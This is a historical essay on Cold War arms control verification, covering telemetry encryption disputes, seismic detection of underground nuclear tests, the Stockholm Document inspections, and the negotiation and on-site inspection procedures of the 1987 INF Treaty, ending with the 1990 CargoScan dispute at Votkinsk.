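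A commentary in the Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* is too favourable about the 1980s when it claims that whenever the Americans raised a question, either the Soviet activity stopped or further information allayed their concern. The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only along a country's borders and facing outwards, because a radar in the interior could help to guide missile defences. In 1983 American intelligence found by satellite that the Soviet Union was building a very large one deep inside Siberia. American complaints did not get it removed, and Moscow admitted only in 1989 that the radar broke the treaty.

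Halsted, in *To Catch a Treaty Cheater*, partly blames Washington for the commission's decline. He writes that President Reagan's defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, told the American commissioner to use the meetings to make accusations instead of resolving doubts. Halsted had worked for the US arms control agency under the previous president and wanted to persuade readers that inspection was overrated, so he had reason to present the older system at its best. But by Halsted's account, Gerard Smith, who negotiated the ABM Treaty, shared his preference and once testified that if he had to choose, he would rather have technical means than inspectors, because inspections could raise ambiguities.

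### The dispute over missile telemetry

The next agreement, SALT II, tried to limit what missiles could do as well as how many launchers each side had. Among other things, it restricted the number of warheads on a missile and the changes each side could make to existing types. Photographs of silos were not much help in checking such rules, and the best evidence came from test flights.

A missile on a test flight radios readings, such as its acceleration and fuel consumption, to engineers on the ground. These signals are called telemetry. American listening stations, ships and satellites recorded Soviet telemetry, and analysts used it to infer the missiles' characteristics. They could estimate a missile's weight, for example, from its engine's thrust and its acceleration.

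In the 1970s Soviet engineers began to encrypt some of these signals. American officials argued that this was concealment, while Soviet officials regarded the readings as their technical secrets. As a compromise, SALT II, signed in June 1979, allowed encryption except where it impeded verification of the treaty.

That rule was difficult to apply. To show that they needed a particular coded signal for verification, the Americans would have had to explain which signals they could intercept and what they learned from them. Soviet engineers could then have hidden exactly those signals. The United States was reluctant to explain, and it went on accusing the Soviet Union of excessive encryption into the 1980s, although the Senate never approved the treaty. The transparency–security trade-off usually concerns what an inspected state reveals, but here the state doing the checking also had to conceal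 how well it could listen. The two sides did not settle the matter until the START treaty of 1991, which banned most encryption of this kind and required each side to hand over recordings of its test flights.

### Explosions underground

Intercepted signals and satellite photographs did even less to reveal small underground nuclear explosions. This problem had divided negotiators since 1958, when the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began talks on banning all nuclear tests.

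Governments could detect most open-air nuclear tests from far away. An explosion in the atmosphere scatters radioactive dust, which winds carry across borders. The United States discovered the first Soviet atomic test in 1949 from such dust, collected by its aircraft. A well-sealed underground test releases little or nothing into the air, but it sends a shock through the rock that seismographs record as they would an earthquake.

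In principle, the first movement that seismographs record can distinguish an explosion from an earthquake. An explosion pushes the surrounding rock outwards in every direction, so every station should first register a push. In an earthquake, two masses of rock slide past each other, so some stations first register a push and others a pull. But the first movement is often the faintest part of the signal, and if the event is small or distant, the background trembling of the ground can hide it, leaving an analyst unable to tell which kind of shock it was. Depth can rule out an explosion, because some earthquakes start deeper than anyone could have drilled, but the depth of a weak shock is also hard to measure.

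Experts from eight countries met in Geneva in the summer of 1958 and designed a network of about 180 listening posts to detect nuclear tests. They accepted that the network would leave some shocks unidentified and that inspectors would have to visit suspicious sites to look for drilling equipment or escaping radioactive gas. American underground tests that autumn produced weaker signals than the experts had assumed, so small explosions would be easier to confuse with earthquakes. American scientists also worked out that a country could muffle a test by setting it off in a very large cavity, where the blast would crush less rock as it pressed on the walls.

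*Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026), an article on what arms control can teach governments about AI, observes that muffling was a real physical effect but that its practical importance depended on assumptions. A cheating state would need suitable geology, and would have to dig the cavity unnoticed and keep the radioactive gas in. Opponents of a test ban assumed a state could do all this, while supporters stressed the difficulty and the consequences of being caught. Science could not settle how much risk was acceptable.

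The Soviet government admitted that seismographs might not be enough without inspectors, but it wanted each inspection to require the host's consent. It argued that compulsory inspections would collect information irrelevant to the test ban, "in short, espionage" (a phrase Coe and Vaynman take from Warren Heckrotte's study of the talks). It later accepted a yearly quota, and by early 1963 Khrushchev was offering three inspections a year while the United States was asking for seven.

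Daley describes both figures as political judgements about how much uncertainty each government should accept. Neither came from a seismologist's calculation. As a rough illustration of the difference between them, suppose that seismographs record fifty unidentified shocks a year and that one is a secret test. Inspectors who choose sites at random have a 6 per cent chance of visiting the right one with three visits and a 14 per cent chance with seven. If ten of the fifty shocks are tests, the chance of visiting at least one test site rises to about 50 per cent with three visits and 81 per cent with seven. Real inspectors would have done better by choosing the most suspicious shocks, though they might also have visited the right place and found nothing. Even so, either quota would have given little protection against a single test but made a long series seriously risky for the state planning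 it.

The governments were fairly close on the number, but they also disagreed about how inspections would work and about the treaty's wording. A visit meant foreigners travelling to a remote part of the Soviet Union, perhaps near military bases. According to a top-secret American paper from 1963, which Coe and Vaynman found in the archives, the main Soviet objection was that access to Soviet territory might reveal more targets for an American strike on Soviet nuclear forces. The paper also reports a "fundamental objection" to any authority on Soviet soil that the leadership did not control. This is an American reading of Soviet motives, but it fits what Soviet diplomats said in public.

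In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but provided for no inspections. Underground tests remained legal as long as their radioactive debris stayed within the testing country's borders. The United States and the Soviet Union moved their testing underground and continued for decades. The negotiators had restricted only what each side could monitor from outside the other's territory, as they did again with limits on missile launchers in 1972.

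### Inspectors in Antarctica

During this dispute, the Soviet Union accepted almost unrestricted inspection in Antarctica. In December 1959 it signed the Antarctic Treaty with the United States and ten other countries. The treaty banned military bases, weapons tests and nuclear explosions on the continent. Each of the twelve countries could send observers to any station at any time and inspect any part of Antarctica from the air. Four years earlier, Khrushchev had immediately rejected such flights over the Soviet Union.

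The Soviet Union had research stations in Antarctica but no missiles or bomber bases, so an observer would learn nothing of use in a war. Coe and Vaynman infer from Soviet acceptance of inspection there that neither ideology nor unfamiliarity with inspection explains why Moscow refused it elsewhere. The inference is reasonable, but it does not show that military secrecy was the whole reason, because Antarctica was also not Soviet territory. Accepting observers there did not require Soviet leaders to tolerate a foreign authority at home. Soviet conduct in Antarctica therefore fits both objections in the American paper of 1963 and does not show which mattered more.

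## Why Moscow accepted inspection in 1986 and Washington then narrowed its demands

In July 1986 American seismologists set up instruments in Kazakhstan, about 200 kilometres from the main Soviet nuclear test site. In September the Soviet Union agreed to let foreign inspectors check military exercises in the European part of its territory, and in December 1987 it signed a treaty that let Americans into its missile bases. Its leaders had refused such visits for thirty years, except in a 1976 treaty on peaceful nuclear explosions. That treaty provided for observers at the largest explosions, but neither side had ratified it.

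### Seismographs in Kazakhstan

The seismologists came under a private agreement between the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, and the Soviet Academy of Sciences, and the American government took no part. Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in March 1985, had stopped Soviet nuclear tests that August and wanted the United States to stop too. American officials had long objected that nobody could verify a test ban well enough, and letting Americans monitor the Soviet test site from nearby was a good answer to that objection.

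The scientists had no Soviet tests to record during the moratorium, so they measured background noise and how well the local rock carried seismic waves. This helped them work out how small an explosion they could detect. When Soviet testing resumed in February 1987, the authorities had them switch off their equipment during the explosions. The project was therefore weak as monitoring, and Moscow could have ended it at any time, but it put foreigners with sensitive instruments near one of the most secret places in the country.

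Soviet diplomats were much less forthcoming at the Geneva talks on intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF), which were ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Overview of the INF Negotiations* (1988), a history prepared for the Senate's review of the treaty, reports that the United States proposed on-site inspection in February 1986. Soviet leaders were already speaking well of inspection in public, but their delegation called the American verification proposals "premature" and did not mention on-site inspection.

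### The Politburo argument and the Stockholm Document

The larger change concerned conventional forces. Since January 1984, thirty-five states had been meeting in Stockholm to find ways to make a surprise attack in Europe more difficult. Western governments wanted a right to inspect, so that a country alarmed by large troop movements could find out whether they were only an exercise. In the late summer of 1986 Eduard Shevardnadze, the Soviet foreign minister, began to argue openly with military leaders, saying that American demands for inspection were fairly harmless.

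The Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, discussed the dispute in August. Oleg Grinevsky, who led the Soviet delegation in Stockholm, said that inspection would also let the Soviet Union learn important things about American forces. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, objected that inspectors would discover that the Soviet divisions in Europe were weak and disorganized and "see all that shame". The political members outvoted him. Coe and Vaynman take this account from a book by the historian Robert Service, so the quotation is second-hand. The outcome is not in doubt, because Akhromeyev himself told the Stockholm conference on 29 August that his government would accept inspection.

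The conference adopted the Stockholm Document in September. Governments had to announce large exercises at least 42 days in advance, and any government that doubted another's compliance could demand an inspection. The host had to agree within 24 hours and admit up to four inspectors within 36 hours. They then had 48 hours to inspect from the ground, the air or both. A state did not have to accept more than three inspections a year and could keep inspectors out of military installations and other restricted places. Inspectors could still watch troops in the field, which was what worried Akhromeyev.

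The Stockholm rules applied from the Atlantic to the Urals. They covered the most populous part of the Soviet Union and the American forces in Western Europe, but none of the United States. Soviet leaders accepted this, although in 1955 they had complained that Eisenhower's plan for agreed flights left out American bases abroad. They also accepted inspection without any reduction in forces, which Moscow had called espionage since the 1950s. Stockholm is therefore better evidence of a real change of mind than the later missile treaty, where the Soviet Union got something substantial in return. An American team carried out the first inspection, of a Soviet exercise near Minsk, in August 1987.

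In October 1986 Gorbachev met President Reagan in Reykjavik and extended the concession to nuclear missiles. According to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, he accepted in principle that the two sides would exchange data, watch each other's missiles being destroyed and inspect the sites where any remained. Coe and Vaynman cite the papers of Vitaly Kataev, a Soviet arms adviser, which show that officials preparing for the meeting were interested in inspecting missile factories. Because these papers date from 1986, they are better evidence of genuine Soviet interest than any memoir. But in December the Soviet negotiators in Geneva were still agreeing with the Americans on principles and avoiding the details.

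### What Moscow offered in 1987

The INF talks had also stalled because Gorbachev had tied them to limits on American missile defences. On 25 February 1987 Alexander Yakovlev, one of his advisers, urged him in a memorandum to drop the link. According to the National Security Archive's summary (2019), Yakovlev's main argument was that the Iran arms scandal had weakened Reagan and that Moscow needed a bold initiative if it wanted any agreement before he left office. Yakovlev also argued that an announcement would soften the European reaction to an upcoming Soviet nuclear test. The Politburo agreed the next day.

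The United States presented its detailed inspection proposals in March. When Secretary of State George Shultz raised verification in Moscow on 14 April, Gorbachev offered him a more extensive verification system than Washington was prepared to accept, according to the National Security Archive. Yuli Vorontsov, who led the Soviet negotiators, said the Americans would send inspectors only to the gates of missile factories, while his government would let them inside. Another Soviet negotiator, Alexei Obukhov, told reporters that his side stood for "verification and inspection everywhere", according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Rejects New Soviet Proposal*.

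The draft treaty that Soviet diplomats presented on 27 April was less generous. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency writes that it included most of the American measures in some form, but not the inspection of suspect sites, meaning undeclared places where a government might be hiding missiles. It did claim a right to inspect both American bases abroad and private factories that worked for the American government.

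By June the Americans were asking for access to any place owned or operated by either government where the missiles might be. This wording would probably have opened more of Soviet industry than of American industry, because the Soviet state owned nearly all of its country's factories, while private companies made many American weapons. The Soviet version also asked more of the other side, seeking access to American bases anywhere abroad and to any site in the areas of Western Europe where American missiles were deployed.

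The negotiating record is more complicated than the National Security Archive's account, in which Moscow surprised the Americans by accepting their "any time and place" proposal. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency had some reason to play up Soviet reluctance, since it was presenting the treaty as an American success, but its description of the Soviet draft is specific. Gorbachev may have offered Shultz more than his diplomats then wrote down. Moscow had certainly agreed to far more inspection than ever before, which was enough to make Washington consider what Soviet inspectors would see.

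### When Washington first asked for anywhere, anytime inspection

Documents suggest that the United States first proposed anywhere, anytime inspection in the INF talks on 12 March 1987. This was a right to visit any suspected site at short notice, without refusal. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency lists short-notice inspections of suspect sites among the provisions that American negotiators presented that day. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Unveils Plan to Verify Missile Cuts* reported them the same week as new and probably the most sweeping that anyone had submitted in arms negotiations. Coe and Vaynman place the proposal in the first round of INF talks, which they date from 1980 to 1983, but their source is a newspaper article of 11 March 1987, which fits the later date much better.

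*An Assessment of the Utility of On-Site Inspection for INF Treaty Verification* (Baker, Hart and Doherty, 1983) examined for the Pentagon's Defense Nuclear Agency how inspectors might check limits on shorter-range Soviet missiles. It described the United States as still "considering" on-site inspection as one of several measures, which is fairly strong evidence that the government had not yet demanded the right to go anywhere. Before making that demand, the United States had proposed very broad inspection rights in the separate talks on chemical weapons in 1984, and this may have confused later accounts.

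The Soviet delegation walked out of the first round of talks in November 1983, as the first American missiles arrived in Western Europe. Until then the two sides had been arguing mainly about how many missiles each could keep. Washington made its most intrusive inspection demand in the successful second round, months after the Politburo had overruled Akhromeyev. This timing complicates Coe and Vaynman's argument that the first round failed and the second succeeded partly because the United States replaced an intolerable inspection demand with a more careful one.

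### The American retreat

Officials told the Los Angeles Times that the plan of March 1987 would have stationed about 200 people from each side at six to fourteen of the other's missile facilities. Inspectors could also demand to see a suspect site elsewhere, which in principle included CIA headquarters. One official said that if Soviet inspectors asked to go there, the Americans would ask to see the headquarters of the KGB, the Soviet security service. He expected this threat to keep both sides reasonable, because the Soviet Union had more to lose.

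Other officials had doubted this sort of argument for years. Baker and colleagues had warned that inspection would have to be fairly intrusive to work well, and that Washington and its allies might object to such rules whether or not Moscow agreed. They devoted a chapter to what inspection would mean for the American army's Pershing missiles, including what else inspectors might learn during their visits. In the 1984 argument over chemical weapons, the office of the Secretary of Defense favoured "unimpeded" access to all military and government-owned facilities. The intelligence agencies, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the State Department opposed it, according to a CIA memorandum that Coe and Vaynman quote. They did not want to propose rules that the United States could not itself accept.

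An account of the negotiations in The Foreign Service Journal (2012) says that substantial elements in the Reagan administration wanted no agreement and argued for anywhere, anytime inspection because it was unrealistic. This tactic relied on Moscow refusing, so it became dangerous when Soviet diplomats began to talk about inspection everywhere.

During 1987 the debate therefore turned to the secrets that Soviet inspectors might learn about American stealth aircraft, advanced radar or the industrial processes used in military factories. Critics called the scheme the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it might let Soviet officers inspect a Kellogg's cereal plant. The CIA recommended abandoning on-site inspection, according to an October 1987 newspaper article that Coe and Vaynman cite. A senator also argued that Congress would have to pass a law before Soviet officials could enter private companies'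 premises.

The United States gave a different official reason for the retreat. In July, Gorbachev agreed to eliminate all the missiles in question worldwide, whereas the Reykjavik formula would have let each side keep 100 warheads on the longer-range ones. According to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, the United States then reconsidered suspect-site inspection, weighing what it would gain against Soviet access to sensitive facilities and private property, and decided that something short of inspection anywhere, anytime would better serve its interests. The revised American text of 14 September was simpler. Reagan still called it "the most stringent verification regime" in the history of arms control, according to *Pact Would Create Most Intrusive Scheme Ever to Monitor Compliance* in the Los Angeles Times.

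A total ban needed less inspection partly because it covered only one class of missile. A few hidden weapons usually matter more when the limit is zero, but each side kept thousands of long-range warheads that could reach the same targets, so a handful of hidden SS-20s, the main Soviet missile of the class, would have changed little. A ban also made cheating harder to sustain. If each side could keep some missiles, it would go on building, testing and moving them, and any secret extras would blend in. Once both had to stop production and flight tests, one sighting of a missile would prove a violation, and a hidden force would gradually become unreliable.

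So visiting suspect sites did become less valuable in July. Fear of exposure was probably the stronger reason for the retreat, though, because it appeared first and went further. In March, newspapers were already discussing Soviet visits to American weapons plants, and in November, weeks before the signing, American negotiators were still trying to exclude some of their own sites. General William Burns, then head of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, told Congress in 1988 that anywhere, anytime inspection unnecessarily put American security interests at risk.

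In return, the administration accepted less certainty about Soviet compliance. A defence of the treaty filed with the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* admitted that the agreed inspections could not guarantee that the Soviet Union had no hidden missiles on its territory. American inspectors would only visit listed sites and watch the exits of one missile factory.

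### Explaining the two reversals

One explanation for the turn to inspection is that some missiles had become mobile. Satellites could count missile silos, but the SS-20 travelled on a vehicle that could move at night and hide under a roof. Baker and colleagues name mobile launchers as one reason for renewed American interest in inspection, along with political worry about Soviet compliance. This is good evidence about Washington's motives but explains much less about Moscow's, because Moscow had deployed the SS-20 since 1977 and benefited from the missile being hard to find.

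The Soviet Union might have wanted inspectors to keep track of American cruise missiles, which were also small and mobile. Its demand for access to American bases and private factories fits this explanation. But the first Soviet concessions concerned seismographs and troop exercises, which had nothing to do with mobile missiles. The explanation would be more convincing if Soviet papers from 1983 to 1986 showed officials complaining that they were losing track of the cruise missiles.

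Coe and Vaynman put more weight on Moscow's lower estimate of what inspection would reveal. They cite two former Soviet officials, Alexander Savelyev and Nikolai Detinov, who wrote that several Soviet agencies studied the question and concluded that earlier fears were exaggerated. The agencies had good reason to think so. In 1955 the small Soviet bomber force needed secrecy to survive. Thirty years later the Soviet Union had thousands of nuclear warheads, many of them on submarines, and an inspector at a missile base could not learn enough to make a surprise attack safe.

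However, the Soviet Union had already reached that position in the 1970s and kept refusing inspection. The chief of its General Staff still thought inspection harmful in August 1986, but by then different people's estimates counted. It would help to know whether the agencies finished their studies before Gorbachev and Shevardnadze made up their minds. If they did, the studies may have persuaded the two men; otherwise, the officials may simply have found the answer that their leaders wanted.

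The careful design of the inspections cannot have caused the first Soviet concessions either. Coe and Vaynman stress a sensor that would let Americans identify a banned missile leaving a Soviet factory without seeing the details of a permitted one. This technology helped the two sides finish the treaty, but American engineers began work on specific designs in 1986, and the two governments did not agree to monitor that factory until late 1987. By then, according to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, the Americans had come to think such monitoring unnecessary, and Moscow revived the idea after admitting that the first stages of the banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25 looked alike.

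Gorbachev's wish to control his own military fits the Politburo argument better. Shevardnadze wrote in his memoirs that opposition to inspection was "basically an effort to hide our weaknesses and inadequacies". On this view, foreign inspectors would embarrass the generals without endangering the country, and the generals would find it harder to hide things from Gorbachev. Akhromeyev's objection was much like that of the British ministers who had wanted to hide their bare depots in the 1930s. The politicians in Moscow, however, treated the disorder as the army's secret rather than the state's.

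They may have been too quick to do so. Knowing that the Soviet divisions facing him were in poor condition would have been militarily useful to a NATO commander, whether or not it also hurt Akhromeyev's reputation. Shevardnadze was also on the winning side of the argument and wrote his account later. Records of Gorbachev telling his colleagues that he wanted inspectors as a check on the generals would be stronger evidence.

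Economic strain is a weaker explanation of the inspections. Independent scholars in the late 1980s estimated that the Soviet Union spent 15 to 17 per cent of its national product on its military, which gave it a good reason to want arms agreements. But the strain was not new in 1986. If the need to save money had driven the decision, we would expect the Soviet leadership to have accepted inspection first where it would allow the largest cuts in spending, but the Stockholm Document saved Moscow almost nothing. The National Security Archive's summary of Yakovlev's case for a separate INF treaty also does not mention the economy.

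The most recent explanation is domestic political upheaval. Vaynman (2026), in *Enemies in Agreement*, argues that a change of leader or a wave of unrest in one state makes its rival less sure what to expect, which can make agreement possible. The effect depends on what the rival expected before. States that had got along through informal understandings begin to worry that these will not last, so they write them into an agreement with light monitoring. States that had expected to be cheated begin to think that they might not be, so they will risk an agreement, but only with intensive verification.

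She tests the argument on a new dataset of arms control agreements, comparing pairs of states in volatile and stable periods. She measures volatility in two ways, by changes of cabinet or chief executive and by demonstrations, riots or strikes. A first set of statistical models (logit models) estimates how each kind of volatility changes the probability that two states reach any agreement. A second set sorts the outcomes by how much information the agreement requires the parties to provide, and allows volatility to affect each level differently. The levels matter because the theory predicts light monitoring for some pairs and intensive verification for others, as well as additional agreements.

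Using both measures helps separate the effect of uncertainty from the effect of changed goals. A new leader makes a country less predictable, but he may also want different things from the old one. Both were true of Gorbachev, so a statistical link between new leaders and agreements would not show which mattered. Riots and strikes create uncertainty while leaving the same people in office. If agreements also follow unrest, uncertainty is more likely to be the cause, though unrest can also make a government seek agreements to save money.

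Vaynman gives the INF Treaty the longest chapter in her book, and the American side of the case fits her theory well. The Reagan administration expected the Soviet Union to cheat. Three Soviet leaders died in office between November 1982 and March 1985, and the next, Mikhail Gorbachev, began to act in ways American officials had not predicted. A government facing that uncertainty might reasonably sign a treaty it would once have rejected, provided its inspectors could check Soviet compliance. The theory also explains why the treaty had such strict rules even though relations had been so bad.

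The sequence of events raises two difficulties for Vaynman's explanation. The deaths of Leonid Brezhnev and his successor Yuri Andropov should also have created uncertainty, but the talks collapsed after Brezhnev's death and had not resumed when Andropov's successor, Konstantin Chernenko, died. And a government taking a chance on a partner likely to cheat should have kept the strictest inspection it could get, but Washington gave up its strictest demand just as Moscow was becoming more willing to accept inspection. Vaynman could correctly answer that the rules Washington kept were still intensive by any earlier standard, but we still need the transparency–security trade-off to explain why Washington reduced its demands.

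American domestic politics affected the Soviet side too, but differently. Yakovlev advised Gorbachev to move because he thought that a weakened Reagan, with two years left in office, might still sign something, and that the chance would pass. His reason was not that American intentions had become uncertain.

American assessments from 1985 to 1987 could show how far Vaynman is right about Washington. Her argument would be much stronger if officials wrote that they were willing to sign because they could no longer be sure Gorbachev would cheat. But they might have thought the treaty worth having even if he would cheat wherever he could, because it required the Soviet Union to destroy 1,846 missiles and the United States only 846.

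## How inspection worked under the INF Treaty

The INF Treaty, which Reagan and Gorbachev signed on 8 December 1987, banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, whether nuclear or conventional. Neither side could possess, produce or flight-test them, but the treaty did not cover missiles launched from ships or aircraft. Each side had eighteen months to destroy its missiles with ranges up to 1,000 kilometres and three years to destroy the rest.

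The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles, of which 889 were intermediate-range and 957 shorter-range. The United States destroyed 846, which the National Security Archive divides into 677 intermediate-range and 169 shorter-range. Neither side had to destroy its nuclear warheads. Crews removed the warheads and guidance equipment before destroying a missile, and each government kept them.

### What satellites could not settle

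Analysts using satellites could easily lose track of the Soviet SS-20 missile, which travelled on a twelve-wheeled truck that also raised and fired it. The truck might be in a garage when one satellite passed and in a forest when the next did, so analysts could miss it or count it twice. The missile was also sealed in a canister, so photographs did not show what was inside. Soviet analysts had the same trouble with American cruise missiles, which could leave their bases in groups of sixteen on four launchers.

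The treaty confined inspectors to listed sites, so they could not search the whole country for hidden missiles. They could confirm that the declared missiles existed, watch crews destroy them, and check that nobody was rebuilding the force at the old bases or at one important factory. Finding a secret base elsewhere still depended on satellites and other intelligence.

The treaty made that job a little easier. During the first three years, the United States could ask up to six times a year to see a base for the SS-25, a Soviet mobile missile whose range was too long for the ban to cover. Soviet crews then had six hours to open the shelter roofs and bring the missiles and launchers outside, and had to leave them on display for up to six more hours.

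### The lists and the inspectors

On 1 June 1988, when the treaty took effect, the two governments exchanged updated lists of everything it covered. Harahan, in *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, the official history of the American inspections, reports that the Soviet list had 5,439 items at 130 sites. The American list had 2,332 items at 31 sites in the United States and Western Europe. The items included missiles, launchers, canisters and other equipment. The lists gave each item's dimensions and each site's coordinates, with photographs of the equipment and diagrams showing where inspectors could go.

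The lists gave each side a declaration to check, as the military blueprints that Eisenhower wanted to exchange in 1955 would have done. If inspectors found even one more missile at a base than the lists declared, the host would have to explain it.

The inspectors also needed measurements they could trust, so one team from each side chose and measured samples of the other's equipment, and its figures became the standard for later visits. Lajoie, the general who ran the American inspections, recalls in his talk *The INF Treaty* that Soviet officials first said the SS-20 became too unstable to remove from its canister. They eventually took one out and separated its two stages, and the Americans weighed and measured them with their own instruments.

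In January 1988, Reagan ordered the creation of the On-Site Inspection Agency, which General Roland Lajoie led. It belonged to the Defense Department, but one of its deputy directors came from the FBI to handle counterintelligence. The agency sent American inspectors abroad and escorted Soviet inspectors at American sites. Lajoie liked that it did both, because each government tended to treat the other's inspectors the way its own were treated. His inspectors recorded what they found and sent it to Washington, where other officials judged whether the Soviet Union was complying.

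### Five kinds of inspection

The treaty provided for the following inspections.

| Inspection | Purpose | Timing and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | To check the declared numbers and measurements | July and August 1988 |
| Elimination | To watch the destruction of missiles and equipment | The host gave 30 days' notice |
| Close-out | To confirm that a site had stopped supporting banned missiles | Within 60 days of the site's elimination |
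| Short-notice | To check any eligible listed site, whether active or closed | 20 a year for three years, then 15 for five years and 10 for five years |
| Portal monitoring | To watch what left one factory in each country | Continuous, for up to 13 years |

The baseline inspections were the busiest part of the programme. In sixty days, twenty American teams of up to ten people carried out 114 inspections covering 129 Soviet sites. The remaining site was the missile factory at Votkinsk, where other Americans had begun portal monitoring. Soviet teams inspected all 31 American sites in the same period.

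Inspectors first checked that the missiles to be eliminated were the ones on the list. Soviet crews blew up most of their SS-20s and destroyed 72 by launching them, which the treaty allowed during the first six months. The Americans bolted the motors of their Pershing missiles to a stand, burned off the fuel and crushed the casings. They sawed their cruise missiles in half. Both sides destroyed their last missiles in the final weeks of the three-year period.

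Once a base had lost its missiles and the structures built for them, the host could close it or use it for something else. By the time an American team visited a former Soviet base at Hranice in Czechoslovakia in July 1988, the Czechoslovak army had moved into the barracks. Some SS-20 bases became SS-25 bases, which the treaty permitted. The Americans could return to such places only by using one of their short-notice inspections.

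Each side could make 185 short-notice visits over thirteen years. If the Americans had chosen at random among about 130 Soviet sites, a particular site would have had roughly a 15 per cent chance of a visit in each of the first three years and about an 8 per cent chance in each of the last five. Inspectors could do better than random choice by following up something suspicious in a satellite photograph, and the Soviet commander of a listed base could never rule out a visit.

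### From a message to a signed report

The United States notified Moscow at least sixteen hours before an American team landed to inspect a former SS-20 base in the western Soviet Union. It sent the message through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, two offices that the governments had set up in 1987 to exchange official notices. The message gave the inspectors' names and arrival time, but not the site they wanted to visit.

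The team usually gathered in Frankfurt, collected its equipment and flew to Moscow on an American military aircraft. Soviet escorts met it at the airport. Between four and twenty-four hours after landing, the team leader handed over the name and coordinates of the site to be inspected. Until then, Soviet officials had to plan for a visit to any of 72 bases and support facilities in the western half of the country.

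Once the inspectors named a site, the inspected country had nine hours to get them there, compared with the 36 hours allowed under the Stockholm rules of 1986. It had one hour to stop anyone removing banned missiles or their equipment from the site.

At the base, an officer spent up to an hour explaining the site diagram and any safety hazards. The team then had 24 hours to look round. It could enter any building or vehicle inside the marked boundary that was large enough to hold the smallest item on the list, and look under any cover large enough to hide that item. The inspectors carried tape measures, portable scales, torches and two Polaroid cameras, all of which the two governments had agreed in advance.

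An inspector who saw something that did not match the list first asked the senior escort to explain it. If the answer did not satisfy him, he could ask for a photograph, which the escort took. The escort made two prints, one for each government, so both sides knew exactly what had been recorded.

Many oddities turned out to be harmless. At an air base in Arizona, Soviet inspectors noticed that some American cruise missile canisters were 20 inches shorter than those in the official photographs. Lieutenant Colonel Stephen Boyd, an American escort, told Harahan that the inspectors wondered whether the United States had more models of the missile than it had declared. They asked questions without accusing anyone of cheating. They only noted other differences, in the shape of some training missiles, in their report.

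After an inspection, the team had four hours to finish its report in English and Russian. The report recorded what the inspectors had counted and any unresolved questions. Both team leaders signed two copies and each kept one. Either government could take a question to the Special Verification Commission, where American and Soviet diplomats met in Geneva to discuss compliance.

The first American baseline team followed almost the same steps in July 1988, at an SS-20 base at Rechitsa in Byelorussia. It needed only about eight of its twenty-four hours. But at a base that had changed over to the SS-25, the Americans had to make sure that the new missiles were not disguised SS-20s.

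### Telling an SS-20 from an SS-25

The SS-25 was an intercontinental missile with a range of about 10,500 kilometres. It had three stages and the SS-20 had two, but their first stages were outwardly similar and their canisters were about the same size. Soviet workers had assembled the SS-20 at Votkinsk, a closed city near the Urals, and still assembled the SS-25 there. The Americans worried that the factory might keep making SS-20s and ship them as SS-25s.

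At a converted base, inspectors could tell the two types of missile apart by their warheads, because an SS-20 carried three and an SS-25 carried one. Nuclear warheads give off neutrons, some of which pass through the missile and its canister. In the summer of 1989 an American team measured the neutrons from both types to obtain reference figures. Later teams took readings outside the canisters and compared them with these figures. If a reading differed from the reference by more than 50 per cent, the host had to open the canister. The inspectors could also choose one canister at random to be opened, whatever the readings.

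This test was no use at the factory, because missiles left it without their warheads. The Americans instead looked at the length of the second stage, which was 2.87 metres on the SS-20 and 3.07 metres on the SS-25, according to Harahan. They had to detect this 20-centimetre difference while the missile was in a canister inside a railway wagon.

Up to thirty Americans lived beside the Votkinsk factory in a compound of about two and a half acres. Most were civilian employees of an American company, working under a few military officers. They watched the exits day and night and patrolled the 4.7-kilometre perimeter, but they could not enter the factory. When a wagon large enough to carry a banned missile came out, they stopped it and measured the canister inside.

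Inspectors could also have eight canisters opened each year. As a rough illustration, if forty missiles left the factory in a year and one was a disguised SS-20, eight random openings would have a 20 per cent chance of finding it. If five were disguised, the chance of finding at least one would be about 69 per cent. As with the inspection quotas for a test ban, the openings made repeated cheating risky but could easily miss a single case.

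They might also have missed more than this calculation suggests. Harahan writes that an inspector could tell which missile was in an open canister by looking inside. Lajoie was less confident, because the inspectors looked in from the front and had difficulty seeing past the third stage. He feared that a shorter missile could travel inside a sleeve made to look like an SS-25. The Americans wanted an instrument they could push into the canister to measure the second stage, and an X-ray machine that could check every missile without opening anything.

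The X-ray machine, called CargoScan, stood in its own building at the American compound, where a cable pulled each missile wagon along a track. An accelerator on one side sent a beam of X-rays through the wagon, the canister and part of the missile, and detectors on the other side recorded how much got through. Thick or dense material blocks more X-rays, so the image could show where a stage began and ended. The inspectors could then measure the length and diameter of the second stage and compare them with the figures for the SS-20.

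Lajoie admitted that the Soviet Union was unlikely to cheat at the one place in the country where thirty Americans lived permanently. A government that wanted secret SS-20s would do better to build them elsewhere, but that would require a second assembly plant, with workers, railway deliveries and perhaps new buildings that satellites might notice. CargoScan could not prevent the Soviet Union from building a second plant, but it could stop it from using its existing one to make the missiles.

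### The dispute over CargoScan

The treaty allowed the Americans to use X-ray equipment, but the two sides took more than a year to agree how it would work. They settled most of the rules in a memorandum of December 1989, and the X-ray source was in place the following month. American experts declared the system ready, but in late February 1990 Soviet officials objected to several of the arrangements, including X-ray safety, the procedures for operating the machine together and the storage of its images on magnetic tape.

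The tapes probably worried the Soviets because the SS-25 was a permitted missile and one of their most modern. The Americans had a right to know the size of its second stage, but an image clear enough to show the edges of a stage might also show something of the motor. Unlike an inspector's memory of looking into a canister, a tape could also go to American analysts with better equipment, who could study it long after the train had left.

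On 1 March a missile wagon came out of the factory. Lieutenant Colonel Roy Peterson, the American commander, had it measured and asked for a scan. The Soviet officials refused because they did not accept that CargoScan was ready. Both sides agreed to leave the wagon in a heated building inside the compound, where the Americans watched it for more than a week while the two governments argued.

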